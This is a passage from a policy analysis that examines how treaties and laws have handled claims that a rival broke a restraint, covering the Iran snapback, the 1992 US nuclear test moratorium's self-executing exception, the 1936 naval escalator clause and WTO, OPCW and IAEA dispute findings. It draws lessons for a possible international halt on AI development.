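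Neither account fully fits the dates. The IAEA gave these dates in a report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety at the end of June 2025, after the Israeli and American strikes. Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation on 2 July, eight weeks before the E3 notified the Council. The snapback therefore cannot have caused the original loss of access.

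Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, nearly eight weeks after the E3 say the sanctions returned. On the same day, the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The timing suggests the resolution was the immediate cause, though the snapback had probably already made Iran less willing to cooperate.

Iran says the attacks made normal inspections impossible. In November 2026 Iran, China and Russia told the board that full inspections depended on an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Iran had allowed every scheduled inspection at the undamaged Bushehr power station that year, which is consistent with its explanation. But Iran also has a legal reason not to blame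 the sanctions, because saying that they made it end cooperation would come close to admitting that they exist.

The bombing also makes it hard to judge whether sanctions slowed enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded that the June 2025 strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 centrifuges. If Iran has enriched little uranium since then, the strikes alone would be enough to explain it. The IAEA cannot confirm whether Iran has enriched little, because it has had no access to the enrichment sites.

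Iranian officials warned in September 2025 that the return of sanctions could lead Iran to leave the NPT (Security Council Report, 2025). By October 2026, members of parliament had registered ten proposals for withdrawal, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. On 23 November a senior lawmaker said parliament would act quickly once the state's leadership decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman said there had been no such decision.

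More than a year after the snapback, Iran had not carried out its most serious threat. It may never have meant to, since after withdrawing it could no longer argue that its programme is lawful and under inspection. Or it may be keeping the threat for later. A withdrawal now would be just as hard to attribute to the snapback, because lawmakers who want one cite the war as well as the sanctions.

### The referral of September 2026

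On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador to the agency called the resolution "dangerous and entirely counterproductive" and said that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible. Two weeks later President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

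The board had last referred Iran in 2006, and that referral led to the sanctions that the snapback was later designed to restore. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any resulting resolution.

Critics of the snapback can say that the E3 wanted inspectors back at Iran's nuclear sites, and that a year later the board was complaining that they still had no access. Supporters can answer that without the snapback the Western governments would have had no UN sanctions by September 2026, and that the referral would have been their only route to new ones. The supporters are almost certainly right about that. The evidence since 2025 can't settle whether sanctions that Russia and China ignore are worth having, because the effects of the sanctions are too hard to separate from those of the war.

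Security Council Report suggests the best solution would be a settlement between Iran and the United States, endorsed by the Council, that lifts the UN sanctions again. Qatar told the Council on 3 December 2026 that it was still trying to restart talks between the two, according to Head Topics' *اتهام محاصره تنگه هرمز توسط ایران در شورای امنیت سازمان ملل*. If the talks succeeded, the Council could declare the old resolutions terminated without saying when they ended. The E3 could then say the sanctions had just ended, while Russia, China and Iran could say they had ended in 2025.

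## Nuclear test and battleship limits that lapse when another country goes ahead

The closest precedent for an AI halt law with a suspension clause is an American law on nuclear testing. From 1 October 1996, it barred the United States from testing nuclear weapons underground until a foreign state tested one. Governments in the Iran dispute fought over who had the right to declare a breach, but the American law gives nobody that right.

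A 1936 naval treaty similarly allowed countries to exceed its battleship limits if another country did so, but it specified who could declare that this had happened and required a waiting period. Britain, France and the United States used this provision in 1938 after Japan refused to tell them what it was building.

### From Russia to any foreign state

By the summer of 1992 Russia and France had stopped testing, and many members of Congress wanted the United States to join them. On 4 June the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium proposed by Mike Kopetski, a Democrat from Oregon. The ban would hold unless the President certified that a former Soviet republic had tested during the year, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*.

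The Senate preferred a longer plan by Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. It began with a nine-month moratorium, then allowed up to fifteen tests, mostly for safety, and banned all underground testing after 30 September 1996. The draft that Hatfield introduced on 3 August, printed in the Congressional Record, had no exception to the final ban. Exon nevertheless told the Senate that a Russian test after the 1996 deadline would lift the ban. Senator Sam Nunn wanted a second exception that would apply if China had not agreed to a moratorium by 1998. The Senate adopted a modified text by 68 votes to 26.

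The final wording of the exception covered every country. Thomas Graham, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in early 1993, recalls that earlier drafts named only Russia. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*, he explains that the sponsors widened the exception as a concession to the White House, which opposed the ban and hoped a Chinese test would end it.

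President George H. W. Bush signed the law reluctantly on 2 October 1992. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he complained that it made American testing "dependent on actions by another country" instead of on American security needs. Any suspension clause, including one in an AI law, is open to that objection, because a rival's decision to resume doesn't by itself show that resuming would be wise.

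### The clause, word by word

Lawyers usually cite the clause as section 2530 of title 50 of the US Code. Congress moved it to section 6121 of title 10 on 18 December 2025 without changing the sentence, as Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* records. The ban applies "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", and the sentence then ends "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". Nearly every phrase matters:

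- **"A foreign state"** covers allies and minor powers as well as rivals. A country that poses no threat to the American lead in weapons design can still end the ban.
- **"Conducts"** requires an actual test. Digging a shaft or announcing a plan isn't enough.
- **"A nuclear test"** has no definition and no minimum size. The ban itself covers an "underground test of nuclear weapons", so the exception may be wider than the ban. It could include a foreign explosion for civil engineering, for example.
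- **"After this date"** excludes China's last test, on 29 July 1996. The test that the Bush White House had hoped for came two months too early.
- **"At which time"** gives immediate effect, with no notice to Congress and no waiting period.
- **"Is lifted"** removes the whole ban, whereas a narrower clause might have allowed one American test in reply to one foreign test. Nothing restores the ban if the foreign state stops.

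The clause also does not specify who declares that another country has tested, or what proof is required. The sponsors did require certification elsewhere in the same amendment. The President could test a weapon's reliability only after certifying to Congress that the test was vital to national security, and Congress then had 60 days to block it. The sponsors probably saw no need for certification with foreign tests, since the underground explosions they had in mind show up on seismographs around the world.

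Kopetski's House amendment, by contrast, had a certification trigger:

| | Kopetski amendment | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The President | Nobody named |
| Whose test counts | A former Soviet republic's | Any foreign state's |
| When the ban ends | When the President certifies a test | When the test happens |
| Can the ban outlast a foreign test? | Yes, if the President does not certify it | No |
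| Way to restore the ban | None, but it would have lasted only a year | None |

A certification trigger gives the ban a clear end date and makes one person answerable for the finding. It also lets that person ignore a foreign test that doesn't matter. But a President who wants to resume testing could certify a doubtful one. The enacted law requires no certification, so the President's lawyers would probably be the first to decide whether the ban still applied. A court would consider the question only if somebody with a right to sue challenged their decision.

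### A ban that lapsed without an announcement

Three countries have openly tested nuclear weapons since the ban took effect, as von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, recounts:

| Date | State |
|---|---|
| 11 and 13 May 1998 | India |
| 28 and 30 May 1998 | Pakistan |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea |
| 25 May 2009 | North Korea |
| 12 February 2013 | North Korea |
| 6 January and 9 September 2016 | North Korea |
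| 3 September 2017 | North Korea |

All three governments announced their tests, so nobody needed a declarer to establish that they had happened. On the plain wording of the law, the American ban ended with India's test on 11 May 1998, a little over nineteen months after it began. Later tests made no legal difference. If the exception had still been limited to Russia, as in the earlier drafts, none of the three countries' tests would have ended the ban.

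No official had to announce that the ban was over, and it is hard to find a government document that says so outright. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the clause and adds that several foreign states have tested since 1996, but does not say that the ban has ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* calls on Congress to amend the clause so that it checks the President's power to resume testing, which would be much less necessary if the old ban were still in force.

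The better reading is that Congress re-enacted the sentence in December 2025 without reviving the ban, which had lapsed 27 years earlier. Foreign tests since 30 September 1996 still count under the sentence, and moving a law from one title to another doesn't usually change its meaning. Someone could argue that re-enactment did revive the ban, since legislators don't normally pass a prohibition that has already ended.

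The lapse did have a legal effect. In June 1996 Senator Jon Kyl proposed letting the President conduct nuclear tests after the deadline if the United States had not ratified a test ban treaty. The White House opposed him but accepted that the existing law would block a test. It said preparations would take a year or more, leaving time to get "legislative relief" from Congress, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996). After May 1998 a President no longer needed that relief, though treaties still forbade tests in the atmosphere and underground tests above 150 kilotons, and a President would still need money for a test.

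### Why the United States still did not test

The United States had its first occasion to resume testing before the ban began. On 3 July 1993, President Clinton extended the nine-month moratorium and warned that if another nation broke it, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. Within weeks, China was preparing to test.

In early September the cabinet-level officials met in the White House Situation Room, and the national security adviser asked whether the policy should change. Graham remembers that after a silence the defence secretary, Les Aspin, answered, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do." Everyone agreed. Bush had made essentially the same point in his objection the year before, but he had used it to defend testing.

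China tested on 5 October 1993 and seven more times by July 1996, and France tested six times in 1995 and 1996. The United States did not test in response. Von Hippel, who had joined the White House science office in September 1993, had urged the President's science adviser not to carry out the July threat. He expected Russia and Britain to follow an American test, which would have hurt the American campaign to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995.

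By 1998 the United States had also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. Senator Carl Levin had argued in the 1996 debate that a state that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. The Senate refused to approve the CTBT in 1999, which weakens that argument, though the United States has not withdrawn its signature.

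India's testing did not change what the United States could gain from another test of its own. The United States had already carried out 1,054 tests, and from 1993 it funded computer models and laboratory experiments that could replace them. The head of the agency that maintains American warheads said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that renewed testing would mostly help Russia and China, because they have tested less and would have more to learn.

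The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy ruled out new tests unless they were necessary for the "safety and effectiveness" of the arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The decision to test therefore depended on the condition of American warheads, rather than on whether another country tested, as it had under the 1992 clause.

So a suspension clause can lapse without setting off a race, but this history is only partly reassuring for AI. The United States gained little from being free to test because it was far ahead and had a substitute for testing. It also needs two to three years to prepare a full test. An AI company with an idle data centre could restart much sooner, and would probably want to.

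### What counts as zero

India's explosions were large enough for foreign seismologists to detect, and India wanted the credit for them. The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting experiments so small that governments disagree about whether they count as tests.

The chain reaction in a nuclear explosion is supercritical, meaning that each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives squeeze some plutonium but the reaction dies out. The United States carried out 34 of these between 1992 and May 2024, and neither its own ban nor the CTBT forbids them. In a hydronuclear experiment, the reaction becomes barely supercritical and grows briefly, and it may release less energy than the chemical explosives that started it.

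The CTBT bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The American position is "zero yield", which rules out any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind", in the words of a State Department report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Service also cites a National Academies study suggesting that Russia and China may regard hydronuclear experiments as permitted.

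The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019) disputes that countries interpret the treaty differently. It points out that Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear powers have all publicly affirmed that the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its yield. That is good evidence of what they accepted, but it isn't conclusive, because a government could agree that all nuclear explosions are banned and still deny that a hydronuclear experiment is an explosion.

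American officials once took a similar view. According to Graham, the cabinet-level group agreed in the spring of 1993 that a test ban should have no threshold, and in the same discussion agreed to exempt experiments with yields equivalent to up to four pounds of explosive. The United States, Britain and France had moved to a true zero-yield standard by late 1995.

This matters for the 1992 clause because "nuclear test" presumably means the same thing in the ban as in its exception. If an experiment with a yield of a few pounds counts as a test, the clause bans the United States from conducting one and lifts the ban when Russia does. If it doesn't count, the clause does neither. The four-pound exemption suggests that American officials of the time did not consider such small experiments tests, so it is doubtful that Congress meant one to lift the ban. The question has no practical effect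 today only because tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea have already lifted the ban.

### Secret tests and an order to test "on an equal basis"

At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some of his officials said this meant "noncritical" tests without a nuclear explosion, which the United States was already doing. Trump then told CBS's *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were testing secretly, "way underground where people don't know what's happening with the test," Russia Matters reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was still unclear in mid-December what, if anything, would change.

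Trump didn't legally need the accusation, since the 1998 tests were enough to free him from the clause. He used the accusation to justify a policy of doing what other countries did. In effect, he wrote his own suspension clause and made himself the one who could declare a defection, with no standard of proof.

The accusation has some official support. The State Department has stated in every compliance report since 2019 that Russia carried out nuclear weapons experiments with a yield above zero. It was more cautious about China, criticizing mainly a lack of transparency, until February 2026. That month, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it to avoid detection.

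The United States and Russia both denied breaking their moratoria. President Putin had already said in October 2025 that if others tested, "we will respond in kind". After Trump's order, he told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for a Russian test. Two years earlier, a Russian deputy foreign minister had suggested that the United States might be getting ready to test in Nevada, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*. When each side promises to test if the other does, one side's mistaken belief that the other has tested can lead both to resume testing.

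The CTBT's monitoring organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. Its head, Robert Floyd, replied to DiNanno that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question. The organisation later described two very small seismic events, seconds apart, but could not establish their cause from that data alone. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so its findings are strong evidence against a large test but cannot rule out a tiny or well-muffled one.

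In August 1997, when the American test ban was less than a year old and no country had openly tested since it began, sensors picked up a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site, and some American officials suspected a nuclear test. The Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed the suspicion. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and a panel convened by the CIA concluded that it was not nuclear. If an administration eager to test had treated the first reports as proof, the clause would not have required it to wait for the seismologists' findings.

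A self-executing trigger therefore worked well enough for tests that governments announced, but would have worked badly for tests they denied. A country that secretly resumed AI development would have strong reason to deny it, and no worldwide network of sensors exists to detect training runs.

### Battleships and Japan's silence

The naval clause was written because the treaty's signatories worried that Japan would build bigger battleships than the treaty allowed. In 1922 the main naval powers had agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the agreement, and in January 1936 it walked out of the London conference on a replacement. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936 that kept the 35,000-ton limit and required them to tell each other every year what they planned to build.

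As one safeguard, the treaty's 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if any of the 1922 powers had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose. The increase was automatic and required no intelligence gathering, because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline. Waiting for the deadline had a drawback, though, because Britain had to order guns for its new King George V class before then and chose 14-inch ones. The United States was able to switch its next battleships to 16-inch guns.

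The safeguard for tonnage, Article 25, became known as the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits, any party could depart from them, but only as far as it considered necessary for its national security. That party had to notify the others, describing the departure precisely and giving its reasons. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notification, each party was free to depart from the limits unless they had all agreed otherwise.

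Under Article 25, any party could make the declaration, relying on its own judgment about national security. But it had to give its reasons and wait, and the other parties had a chance to bargain over the new limit. The American testing clause requires no explanation or waiting period and gives other countries no chance to bargain.

By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building oversized battleships. On 5 February the three governments sent notes to Tokyo asking for an assurance that it would not exceed the limits without telling them first. In its note, the United States set a deadline of 20 February and warned that, without an assurance, it would have to treat the reports as true.

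Japan refused on 12 February. It argued that sharing building plans was pointless without limits on the number of ships, and that its refusal to answer did not prove that the reports were accurate. On 31 March the three governments notified each other that they were invoking the clause, citing the reports and Japan's refusal. On 30 June, when the three months ended, they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would keep to 40,000 for the time being.

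Japan's reasoning was sound but incomplete. Silence is good evidence of guilt only if an innocent government would have spoken up, and Japan had left the treaty system and had no duty to disclose its plans. It might also have wanted to keep its rivals uncertain. But the three governments were relying on earlier reports as well as Japan's silence, and Japan could have answered those reports with a simple assurance.

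The three governments were right that Japan was exceeding the limits, but they badly underestimated by how much. Japan had begun building the Yamato in November 1937, three months before the notes. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so even the governments' new limit was far below what Japan was building.

Acting on weak evidence was more defensible here than it would be under the testing clause, because a mistake would have done less harm. If Japan had been building ordinary battleships, the parties would have ended up with a higher limit and some unnecessarily large, expensive ships, but they would still have had a limit. A false alarm under the 1992 law would have removed the ban altogether. An AI halt law could follow the naval model by raising the permitted level of development in steps instead of ending the halt at once.

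The three governments did not, however, invoke the escalator clause against Germany or Italy, which were also building battleships of more than 40,000 tons, the Bismarck and Littorio classes, but declared them as 35,000-ton ships. Under an AI law that treated a refusal to answer as evidence of resumption, a government could protect itself in the same way by filing a false report.

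## Handing the finding to arbitrators, technical bodies or a vote

In 1938, Britain, France and the United States decided for themselves what Japan was building. Most accusations of treaty-breaking are made this way. Where a treaty names no judge, each state decides for itself whether another has breached it, and bears the risk of being wrong. Governments have tried to hand that decision to arbitrators, technical experts or a vote of member states.

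### When the treaty names no judge

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets states suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach", which Article 60 defines as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the victim may do either. In a treaty with more parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Under some treaties, one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", and any innocent party may then suspend its performance without the others' agreement. Disarmament treaties are the usual example. A treaty halting AI development would probably qualify too, because each government's restraint depends on that of the others.

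Article 60 does not appoint anyone to decide whether a breach has happened. The accuser must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If one of them objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after twelve months, any party to the dispute can ask for conciliation. The conciliators then have a year to write a report, which is not binding, so the whole process can take more than two years without producing a ruling.

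A state can also leave the treaty in force and take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but that the law excuses as a response to another state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. Its commentary, *Countermeasures*, explains that the accuser must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if it urgently needs to preserve its rights. The response must be proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible. It must stop once the breach has ended and a court with power to bind both sides has the case. The UN Security Council doesn't count as such a court.

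A state that relies on its own assessment "does so at its own risk", in the Commission's words. If it is wrong, its response is itself a breach. The Iran snapback is less risky for accusers, because an honest mistake would bring back the sanctions without putting the accuser in breach.

An accuser that is right about a breach can still choose the wrong response. Mexico taxed soft drinks, ostensibly to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. When two American food companies sued, a tribunal held in 2007 that the tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued that aim without harming protected investors.

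Countermeasures fit an AI treaty badly. They excuse a broken promise only towards the offender, so a government that resumed development in response to one rival's breach would still be breaking its promise to every party that had kept the halt. Countermeasures are also meant to be reversible, and resuming development is hard to reverse because a laboratory keeps what it learned from training a model. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the better legal basis. A country whose halt rests only on its own law needs neither countermeasures nor Article 60, because lifting the halt breaks no promise.

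### Pan Am's flights to Paris

The leading case on self-assessment arose from a dispute between France and the United States over a change of aircraft. American airlines had the right to fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan Am told the French authorities that it would resume the route in May, moving its passengers from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727 in London. France refused, arguing that the two countries' 1946 agreement did not allow a change of aircraft in a third country. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded its 727 at Orly airport and sent it back to London with the passengers still on board.

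The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration. It also prepared to retaliate. On 31 May it ordered a ban on Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris, to start on 12 July. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, so the ban never took effect. While the case was pending, they let Pan Am make 95 of the disputed flights in each direction.

The tribunal published its award on 9 December, about seven months after the American proposal. By two votes to one, it ruled that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the service was continuous. It also advised that the American retaliation had been lawful. *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (United Nations, 1978) says that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others, unless a treaty or an international organisation provides otherwise.

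The arbitrators did require retaliation to be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach, counting the principle at stake as well as the money. They admitted that they could judge this only very approximately, and one of the three, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the response in this case met the test. They also warned that retaliation can provoke more retaliation, and said it should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

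The arbitrators thought that a state could retaliate while it was negotiating, or waiting for a tribunal to form, provided it did everything it could to speed up the arbitration. Once a tribunal could order temporary measures to protect both sides, the state lost the right to start retaliating, at least to the extent that those measures could serve the same purpose. They reasoned that governments would accept arbitration more readily if they did not have to give up all pressure in the meantime.

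This case was easy in one respect, because everybody knew what Pan Am had done. The arbitrators had to interpret an agreement but did not have to find out whether a government was hiding something.

### Arbitrators: American cotton at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization have largely given up the right to judge each other's breaches. A complaint goes to a panel, and the loser can appeal. The members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. As with the Iran snapback, the default works against the accused state, which cannot block the ruling by voting no.

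If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask permission to withdraw trade concessions of its own. The two sides often disagree about whether the loser has complied, and another panel then decides. If they disagree about the size of the retaliation, arbitrators cap it, normally at the level of the harm.

Brazil went through all these stages over American subsidies to cotton growers. It complained in September 2002 and won the appeal in March 2005. The United States changed some of its programmes, but in June 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that these changes were not enough. On 31 August 2009, almost seven years after the complaint, the arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by a fixed $147.3 million a year for some subsidies and by a variable amount for others.

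Brazil never used its permission to retaliate. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and the two governments settled the dispute in 2014. The process led to a result the United States accepted, but only after it had kept many of its subsidies for years. WTO retaliation doesn't compensate for past harm, so it rewards delay. The same rule would be much worse in an AI treaty, because a state that trained new models during seven years of litigation would keep whatever it had gained.

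Ending retaliation can be difficult too. The United States and Canada retaliated in 1999 against a European ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. The Europeans later changed the law, announced that they had complied and argued that the retaliation should stop while the WTO examined that claim. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected this argument and held that retaliation could continue until the offender had fully complied.

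The WTO's dispute system depends on having somebody to hear appeals. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments, which left the body with too few members to hear appeals from December 2019. A losing government could then file an appeal that nobody could hear, as Indonesia did in 2022 after the European Union won a case about nickel ore. WTO members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and without an adopted ruling there is no compliance stage, no arbitrator to set a cap on retaliation and no authorisation to retaliate.

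Some WTO members, including the European Union and China, agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. The European Union also changed its own law in 2021 so that it could retaliate without WTO permission if the other side blocked a case by filing an appeal that could not be heard. This partly restores self-assessment, though the European Union would at least have a panel's ruling. The United States disabled the system without defeating any particular ruling, much as Russia and China have stalled the Iran sanctions committee by refusing to agree on a chair.

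### A technical body: chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. OPCW inspectors could later establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. A joint inquiry with the UN had that mandate until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* recounts.

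On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's member states moved the job of identifying who had used chemical weapons into their own organisation, where no state has a veto. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019, according to OPCW (2026). It must have "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, a lower standard than a criminal court's but a higher one than the mere belief needed to trigger the Iran snapback.

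The team first named an attacker in April 2020, when it concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Latamneh in March 2017. Its investigators had interviewed witnesses and analysed samples from the sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog* reports that Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director general, left any response to the member states, the UN secretary-general and other governments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks* reports that Syria denied the accusations and called the evidence fabricated, and that Russia also rejected the report.

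The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it had used, and Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the team blamed the Syrian air force for another chlorine attack, on Saraqib in 2018. On 21 April the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights, DW reports. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election or hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty since the OPCW began work in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

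Taking away Syria's vote was also close to the most the members could do by themselves. They cannot expel a state, and Russia and China would have vetoed any penalty from the Security Council, as Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* explains.

Russia later complained in the Security Council that the vote had broken the OPCW's long practice of consensus, according to a United Nations meeting summary. But members need consensus only where it is possible, and a strict consensus rule would have let Syria veto its own punishment. A stronger objection is that the 87 states that voted in favor were fewer than half the membership. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so abstaining or staying away did not block it.

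Syria did not cooperate with the team until after President Bashar al-Assad fell in 2024, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026). The first report to benefit from its cooperation came out in January 2026, more than nine years after the October 2016 attack it investigated. According to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), the report found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 named people.

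The new access also showed how much inspectors had missed. Assad's government had declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 more. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The discovery makes Syria's earlier denials much harder to believe, though it doesn't prove who carried out each attack.

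The 2021 suspension of Syria's rights was to last until the director general reported that Syria had completed a list of measures (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Executive Council restored those rights on 9 July 2026, when it had only just approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* notes that the decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus.

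### A vote: the IAEA's Board of Governors

At the IAEA, inspectors gather the facts and governments decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, the inspectors' findings go through the director general to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the breach to the Security Council. The Board can make this finding by a majority of those voting, and no state has a veto.

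In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. Over the following year the inspectors confirmed that Iran had long hidden nuclear work from them. But the Board delayed a finding while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated a pause in enrichment. It found Iran in non-compliance only on 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted some of the paused work. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. Russia and China had abstained in September but voted for the referral.

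Iran rejected the decision as political and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the inspectors lost some of their access. Iran had a point, because in 2004 the Board had expressed concern about South Korea without finding it in non-compliance, although South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium nearly to weapons grade. The Board's defenders could answer that the experiments were small and that South Korea had cooperated once they came to light. Both are sensible reasons for leniency, but they have more to do with how to respond than with whether a breach occurred.

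The Board's power also ends with the referral. Any permanent member of the Security Council can still veto sanctions, as Russia and China could after the 2026 referral.

### The price of an independent finding

The four cases compare as follows:

| | Air Services | WTO cotton case | OPCW team on Latamneh | IAEA Board on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a finding | About 7 months from the American proposal | About 2½ years from complaint to appeal ruling; almost 7 to the cap on retaliation | About 3 years from the attacks; 10 months from the team's start | About 3 years from the exposure of the sites |
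| Who could block it | Either government could refuse binding arbitration | Nobody at the time; since December 2019 the loser can, by appealing | No single state | No single state, though a veto could stop Council sanctions |
| Access to evidence | Facts largely undisputed | Mostly public laws and budgets | Witnesses and samples, without Syria's cooperation | Inspections that Iran could restrict |
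| Did the loser accept it? | Both sides had agreed to be bound on the main question | Eventually, by paying | Not under Assad | No |

Assad's Syria and Iran rejected independent findings against them, so independence evidently does not persuade a government that has something to hide. It seems to matter more to states outside the dispute. Russia and China supported the IAEA's referral of Iran in 2006 but rejected the European declaration of 2025, which required no independent finding. Their relations with the West were also far worse by 2025, which may explain more of the difference than the procedure does.

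Independent findings take time, and the slowest cases were slow for different reasons. Brazil spent years on appeals and compliance hearings, although the evidence was mostly public, and more arbitrators might have helped. They could not have got investigators into air bases in Syria, where Russia's veto left nobody with the power to name an attacker and the Syrian government then would not cooperate.

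A government that fears a rival's AI laboratories are months ahead may not wait three years, or even seven months. The 1978 arbitrators faced a milder version of this problem when they made the right to retaliate depend on whether a tribunal was yet able to protect both sides. On that reasoning, it matters more that a body can order temporary measures quickly than that it can reach a quick verdict. France and the United States agreed on 95 flights while they waited. A temporary order to stop training AI models would be harder to rely on, because the accuser could not observe training as easily as flights.

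## False alarms, missed defections and the incentive to declare

A government that suspects a rival of secretly training forbidden AI models will probably have to decide how to respond before it is sure. Waiting may not settle the matter, since officials still disagree about whether Russia and China carried out tiny nuclear tests years ago. Arms-control writers have mostly worried that governments will do too little about cheating, but economists who study cartels have found that an agreement may survive only if its members sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated.

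### After detection

Around 1960, the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In *After Detection* (1961), he asked what would happen once a state was caught.

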